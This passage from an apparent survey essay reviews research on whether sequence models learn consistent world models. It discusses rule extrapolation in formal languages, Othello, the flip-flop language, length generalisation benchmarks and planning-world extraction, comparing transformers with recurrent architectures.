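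*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows that multi-token prediction can strengthen steps that never occur in the training data. In a small example, the data contain two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, training a simple linear model to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs. In transformers trained on an artificial street network, predicting four tokens ahead raised the average probability of one type of illegal shortcut from 0.002% to 0.013% and lowered the total probability of legal moves from 99.8% to 98.9%. Adding an objective that ties the predictions to the model's later internal vectors partly reversed the harm.

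Zhong and colleagues also trained models on Manhattan's shortest routes. Compression was 0.108 with ordinary training, 0.114 with eight-token prediction and 0.143 with their extra objective. Success at a detour rate of 1% rose from 69% to 73%. These gains are small compared with the difference between training on shortest routes and training on random walks. All these objectives take their targets from the training text, so none scores a prediction after a turn that no driver in the data makes.

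### From small worlds to large language models

The Manhattan and Othello models each learned one world from one kind of behaviour. The experiments show that a transformer can choose legal moves almost perfectly on its training distribution but fail soon after leaving it. Training on varied behaviour greatly reduces the problem. Large language models learn from text by many writers, some of whom record mistakes, detours and failed attempts. It is reasonable to expect a similar weakness on subjects where nearly all the text describes efficient or successful behaviour, but the experiments on small models do not measure how common such subjects are.

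There is little direct evidence. Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats, where the state was the set of arrangements still consistent with the clues. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement, but scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. These scores reflect explicit judgements instead of next-token probabilities, because the researchers asked each model whether a further statement was possible. A pair failed the compression test if the model's answers differed on any of five statements. If errors were independent, a model that judged single statements correctly 84% of the time would score about 0.21. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable.

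Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran a small version of their orbit experiment on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and 10 values of the force on it, without any indication that the values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. The models' training data certainly included Newton's law, so the test shows that they failed to recognise where the law applied.

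Next-latent training has so far had only modest effects on models of ordinary language. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The best next-latent model averaged 59.2% on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training, and was slightly worse at predicting the next token.

Written reasoning may make more difference. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, studied transformers that worked through state-tracking problems step by step. The team adapted the compression and distinction scores to measure how much the sets of active neurons overlap after two prefixes, and concluded that these transformers recover the automaton. A model that writes down each state has an advantage over one that writes only moves, because the state is part of the text and the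 training loss scores it directly.

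## What models do after prefixes absent from training

The training loss does not constrain what a model predicts after a prefix of weight zero, but a trained network still outputs a prediction, determined by its inductive bias. Researchers can study this bias by training networks on an artificial language and then prompting them with strings that the language rules out.

### Completing strings that break a rule

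Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". These strings follow two rules, that the counts are equal and that no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the models eight-letter prompts that no continuation could turn into a proper string, such as "abaaabab". Nearly all of these prompts break the order rule, but a completion can still make the counts equal, in this case by adding "bb". Over 20 training runs, the completions made the counts equal for 43.7% of prompts on average, and for between 34% and 63% in individual runs.

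Untrained networks scored zero, but that is a weak baseline. Of the 251 prompts of this kind, 69 already have equal numbers of a's and b's, so a model that always stopped immediately would score 27.5%. A model that added any missing b's but never wrote another a would succeed on 158 prompts, or 62.9%, which is exactly what the best run scored. Even the most successful network may therefore have learned only to add missing b's, not to balance the letters in general.

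Reizinger and colleagues also trained two sets of models with an extra loss on completions of such prompts. The target completions made the counts equal in the helpful version and left one letter too many in the harmful version.

| Training | Validation loss | Counts equal, average | Counts equal, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 34–63% |
| With harmful examples | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
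| With helpful examples | 0.0199 | 83% | 63–100% |

The models' validation losses are close, but their behaviour ranges from always breaking the equal-count rule to usually keeping it, so no one could have predicted from the losses alone which models would keep the counts equal. The extra examples could change the behaviour this much without spoiling the fit because they used only prompts that the source never produces.

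### Six languages and five architectures

In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with six languages, each defined by two rules. Besides transformers and LSTMs, they tried the xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM, and Mamba, which, like the LSTM, carries a running summary from token to token. A fifth, purely linear model failed to learn the languages at all. The table shows how often completions obeyed one rule after a prompt had broken the other. Chance is the score of a model that picks every token at random.

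| Valid strings | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A b, then letters with an even number of a's | 50% | 86% | 68% | 59% | 45% |
| b's, then an even number of a's | 50% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
| a's, then equally many b's | 15% | 38% | 44% | 30% | 66% |
| Properly nested round and square brackets | 13% | 54% | 69% | 64% | 98% |
| Equal blocks of a's, b's and c's | 0.3% | 7% | 12% | 10% | 19% |
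| Paired brackets, nested or not | 13% | 100% | 77% | 68% | 98% |

No architecture does best on all six languages. The recurrent models do best on the first two, which are regular (a finite automaton can recognise them), although Mamba is not far above chance on the first. The transformer does best on the next three and roughly ties with the LSTM on the last.

The transformer also has trouble with the regular languages on ordinary prompts. Both languages require the model to track whether the number of a's is odd or even, much as the lamp log requires it to track switches. The transformer followed this rule only 39% of the time in one language and 16% in the other, although its test loss was almost the same as the LSTM's. The rule affects only when a string may end, so breaking it adds little to the average loss.

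The ranking is also somewhat fragile. Each score averages five runs and uses the highest accuracy reached, and for some architectures the runs differed widely. For these scores, the models always wrote their most probable next token. When Mészáros and colleagues instead sampled tokens from the predicted probabilities, the LSTM seemed to do best overall.

### Extending the simplest rule

Mészáros and colleagues also ask what a rational predictor should do after a prompt that the source never produces. They adapt Solomonoff's average over computable candidates, in which simpler ones get more weight:

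q(a|x) = Σᵢ w(i|D) · pᵢ(a|x), where w(i|D) is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ⁽ⁱ⁾ · pᵢ(D).

Here D is the training text, and K(i) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes candidate i's predictions after every prefix. Unlike in Solomonoff's predictor, the prompt doesn't change the weights, so the true source stays in the average even if it gives the prompt probability zero.

If two candidate programs fit the training text equally well and one is ten bits shorter, it gets 1,024 times the weight of the other. More text from the same source never changes this ratio. Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge that predictions after prefixes absent from training depend on the initial weights even with unlimited data.

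The preference for short programs therefore needs a justification. Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't provide one, because it holds for any positive weights and covers only text that the source produces. Mészáros and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor, and choose the weights so that the predictor will extend simple explanations. A better defence is that the world seems to contain many regularities that hold across a wide range of situations, so a learner that reuses its rules will probably be right more often than one that makes exceptions. But this defence depends on what the world is like, so it supports only those measures of simplicity that assign short programs to the world's actual regularities.

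Even in the lamp example, which rule is simpler depends on the choice of measure. The keeper who never looks at a lit lamp only ever reports 0. A program that predicts this keeper must store the lamp's state, since the keeper's choices depend on it. After the keeper looks, the program could write either 0 or the stored state. These two instructions are about equally short if the program stores "on" as 1. If it stores "on" as 0, writing the true report takes an extra step, so the false rule of always writing 0 is simpler.

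The lengths of the shortest programs for the same rule in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the languages. Enough data makes this constant irrelevant for prefixes that occur, but it always matters after a prefix of weight zero. The translator may be thousands of bits long even when the rival rules differ in length by only a few bits.

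Simplicity doesn't clearly favour the equal-count rule either. One program for the strings of a's and b's keeps a running difference between the two counts and stops when it reaches zero. Another counts the a's before the first b and stops after that many b's. Both generate the same strings, but after "aaba" the first adds "bb" to make the counts equal, while the second adds one b and stops. Mészáros and colleagues note that the rules of a language can have several equivalent definitions. They conjecture that approximating the ideal predictor would improve rule extrapolation, but whether it would depends on which definition is shortest.

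They show that one transformer learned the order rule before the equal-count rule, which they consider more complex, and they take this as evidence that transformers share a bias toward simplicity. But a network that first learned whichever rule reduced the loss most would learn the rules in the same sequence. Their training strings average 129 letters, so guessing each letter at random would give a loss of about 89 nats per string. A network that has learned the order rule has to predict only where the b's start and where the string ends, which reduces the loss by roughly 80 nats. The equal-count rule reduces it by about another 5.

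The comparison of architectures is also evidence against a single measure of simplicity. An automaton needs only two states to tell odd from even, yet this was harder for the transformer than balancing brackets. If each architecture favours what is simple for it, the account may still be right, but we can't use it to predict what a network will do until we have worked out that network's own measure of simplicity.

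### A withheld opening in Othello

A prefix that never appears in training can lead to a state that is familiar from training. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Othello has four first moves, and they trained one version of the model without the games that began with C5. On held-out games, this model's most probable next move was illegal 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for a model trained on all four openings. Even if the 0.02% averages over all openings, the rate after C5 would be about 0.05%, assuming the rate after the other three is 0.01%.

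The model got nearly all predictions right after prefixes that begin with C5, even though every such prefix has weight zero in the reduced data. But the withheld games can share board states with the training games, because players also move to C5 later in other games and, as Li and colleagues note, different move sequences can lead to the same board. In those cases, the model only needs to recognise a known state after a new sequence of moves. The prefix "sl" is different when the keeper never looks at a lit lamp, because no text by that keeper reaches the state in which the lamp is on and a report is due.

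Another of their experiments shows that a network can sometimes handle unseen states too. They edited a model's activations so that one square of the board appeared to have changed, then compared its most probable next moves with the legal moves on the edited board. In the 1,000 cases where legal play could never have produced the edited position, the predictions contained an average of 0.06 errors per position, compared with 2.59 if the edit had had no effect.

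This success is understandable because whether a move is legal depends on lines of discs, and the lines on an impossible board also occur on many ordinary boards. The training text can therefore support a correct prediction about an unseen state if the relevant rule also applies to states that do occur. The lamp log doesn't support such a prediction, because nothing else in it shows how a lit lamp should affect a report.

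### Rare sequences in the flip-flop language

Liu and colleagues tested transformers on prefixes that the training source can produce but rarely does. They used the flip-flop language, in which every read must return the latest written bit. The training strings had 256 instructions, of which about 80% were "ignore", 10% "write" and 10% "read". In the sparse test strings, 98% of the instructions were "ignore", so the latest write was often far back. In the dense test strings, only 10% were "ignore", so writes and reads were close together.

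In training, about one read in 38,000 (0.9¹⁰⁰) has no write among the 100 instructions before it. Guessing on all of these reads would raise a model's average loss by only about 0.00002 nats per read.

The transformers seemed perfect on new strings from the training source but made scattered errors on both test sets. The number of errors varied greatly between runs and between stages of the same run. A small LSTM, trained on a twentieth as much data, made no errors in any of 100 runs. The LSTM probably does better because a long gap only requires it to repeat a memory step that it performed many times in training, while a transformer has to search all the earlier tokens. Liu and colleagues show that a transformer's attention can become too diluted over a long string or concentrate on the wrong position.

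They trained 10,625 transformers. Bigger networks, more ordinary data and a penalty for diffuse attention all helped, but training on a mixture that included sparse and dense strings helped far more. With this mixture, 6 of 25 runs made no detectable errors. The architecture could therefore represent the right solution, but training on the original data did not reliably find it.

### Inputs longer than any in training

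If the training text has a maximum length, every longer prefix has weight zero. The states are often familiar from training, but the model has to keep updating them for longer than it did there. Suppose a keeper may look at the lamp whether it is on or off, but never switches it more than three times. A network could learn that each switch reverses the state. It could also learn a list in which the lamp is off after zero or two switches and on after one or three. Both solutions are optimal for this keeper, but only the first determines the lamp's state after a fourth switch.

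Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, proved that fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings can recognise exactly the class of languages described earlier, whose automata never return to a state they have left. They then trained transformers and LSTMs on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. As they had predicted, the transformer's best run was perfect on all five languages inside the class and on none of the seven outside it. The transformer never exceeded 52% on parity, which is close to guessing. The LSTM was perfect on all twelve languages.

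A network can also predict well without separating the automaton's states. On one language outside the class, Li and Cotterell's best transformer predicted a valid next symbol 98.3% of the time, but its internal vectors for different states overlapped, and even a nonlinear probe couldn't classify the states perfectly.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to much longer inputs. Its benchmark, StateBench, tests whether models can give the final values of several variables after a series of updates. The paper trains transformers and a recurrent architecture called Gated DeltaNet, each with 275 million parameters, on 8 to 256 updates and tests them on up to 64,000.

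| Kind of update | Similar case | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a value once | A constant | Fail on much longer inputs | Perfect up to 64,000 |
| Overwrite a value | Flip-flop | Fail on much longer inputs | Perfect up to 64,000 |
| Change a value by a fixed amount | Lamp switch | Fail on much longer inputs | Perfect up to 64,000 |
| Swap two values | Shuffled cups | Not fully learned even at training lengths | Perfect at training lengths only, or up to about ten times longer |

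How long an input the transformers could handle depended on how they encoded position. Those with rotary encodings, which represent the distance between tokens, handled inputs roughly ten times longer than those in training. Those without positional encodings got worse as soon as the inputs exceeded the training length.

Much larger commercial models have the same weakness on the harder tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well when updates set or overwrote values. When updates changed a value relative to itself or swapped two values, all four fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. They would probably do much better if they could write and run a short program to carry out the updates.

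Smaller pretrained models also did much better on a series of updates in one familiar test format than when the same problem was worded as changes to spreadsheet cells. A model that had extracted the state and the update rule from the text would have done equally well on both.

### When training recovers the true states

A network is most likely to track states correctly after new prefixes if the way it carries information suits the way the world changes. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, tested this with planning problems such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. In these problems, every action has fixed preconditions and effects. For example, the latest action that affected whether a block is free is enough to determine whether it is free now.

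One study compared standard transformers with models that use stick-breaking attention, which favours the most recent relevant token. If two earlier actions have a relevance score of 0.9 and all others score zero, the later one gets a weight of 0.9 and the earlier one 0.09. The models had to judge whether each action in a sequence was possible in a given world. In most worlds, they trained on sequences of up to 50 actions and were tested on sequences of up to 200. In the larger version of each world, stick-breaking models judged every action correctly in 96% to 99.9% of the test sequences. Standard transformers did so in only 24% to 58%, although they were almost perfect on the training sequences.

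The standard transformers had nevertheless learned much about these worlds. Núñez-Molina and colleagues queried them for the facts that held at each point in the short training sequences, then used majority votes to work out what each action required and changed. A conventional planning program using these rules solved 98% to 100% of new problems. With rules extracted from the long sequences, it solved at most 32%. As with the random-walk model of Manhattan, a model can learn much about a world without reliably tracking its state.

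The models had more help than ordinary text gives, because their training sequences included impossible actions, labelled as such, and information about the starting and final states. The extraction method assumes that each action always has the same effect, which is true in these worlds but not for the lamp. The same switch turns the lamp on half the time and off the other half, so a majority vote would assign the switch the wrong effect even if the network had tracked the lamp perfectly.
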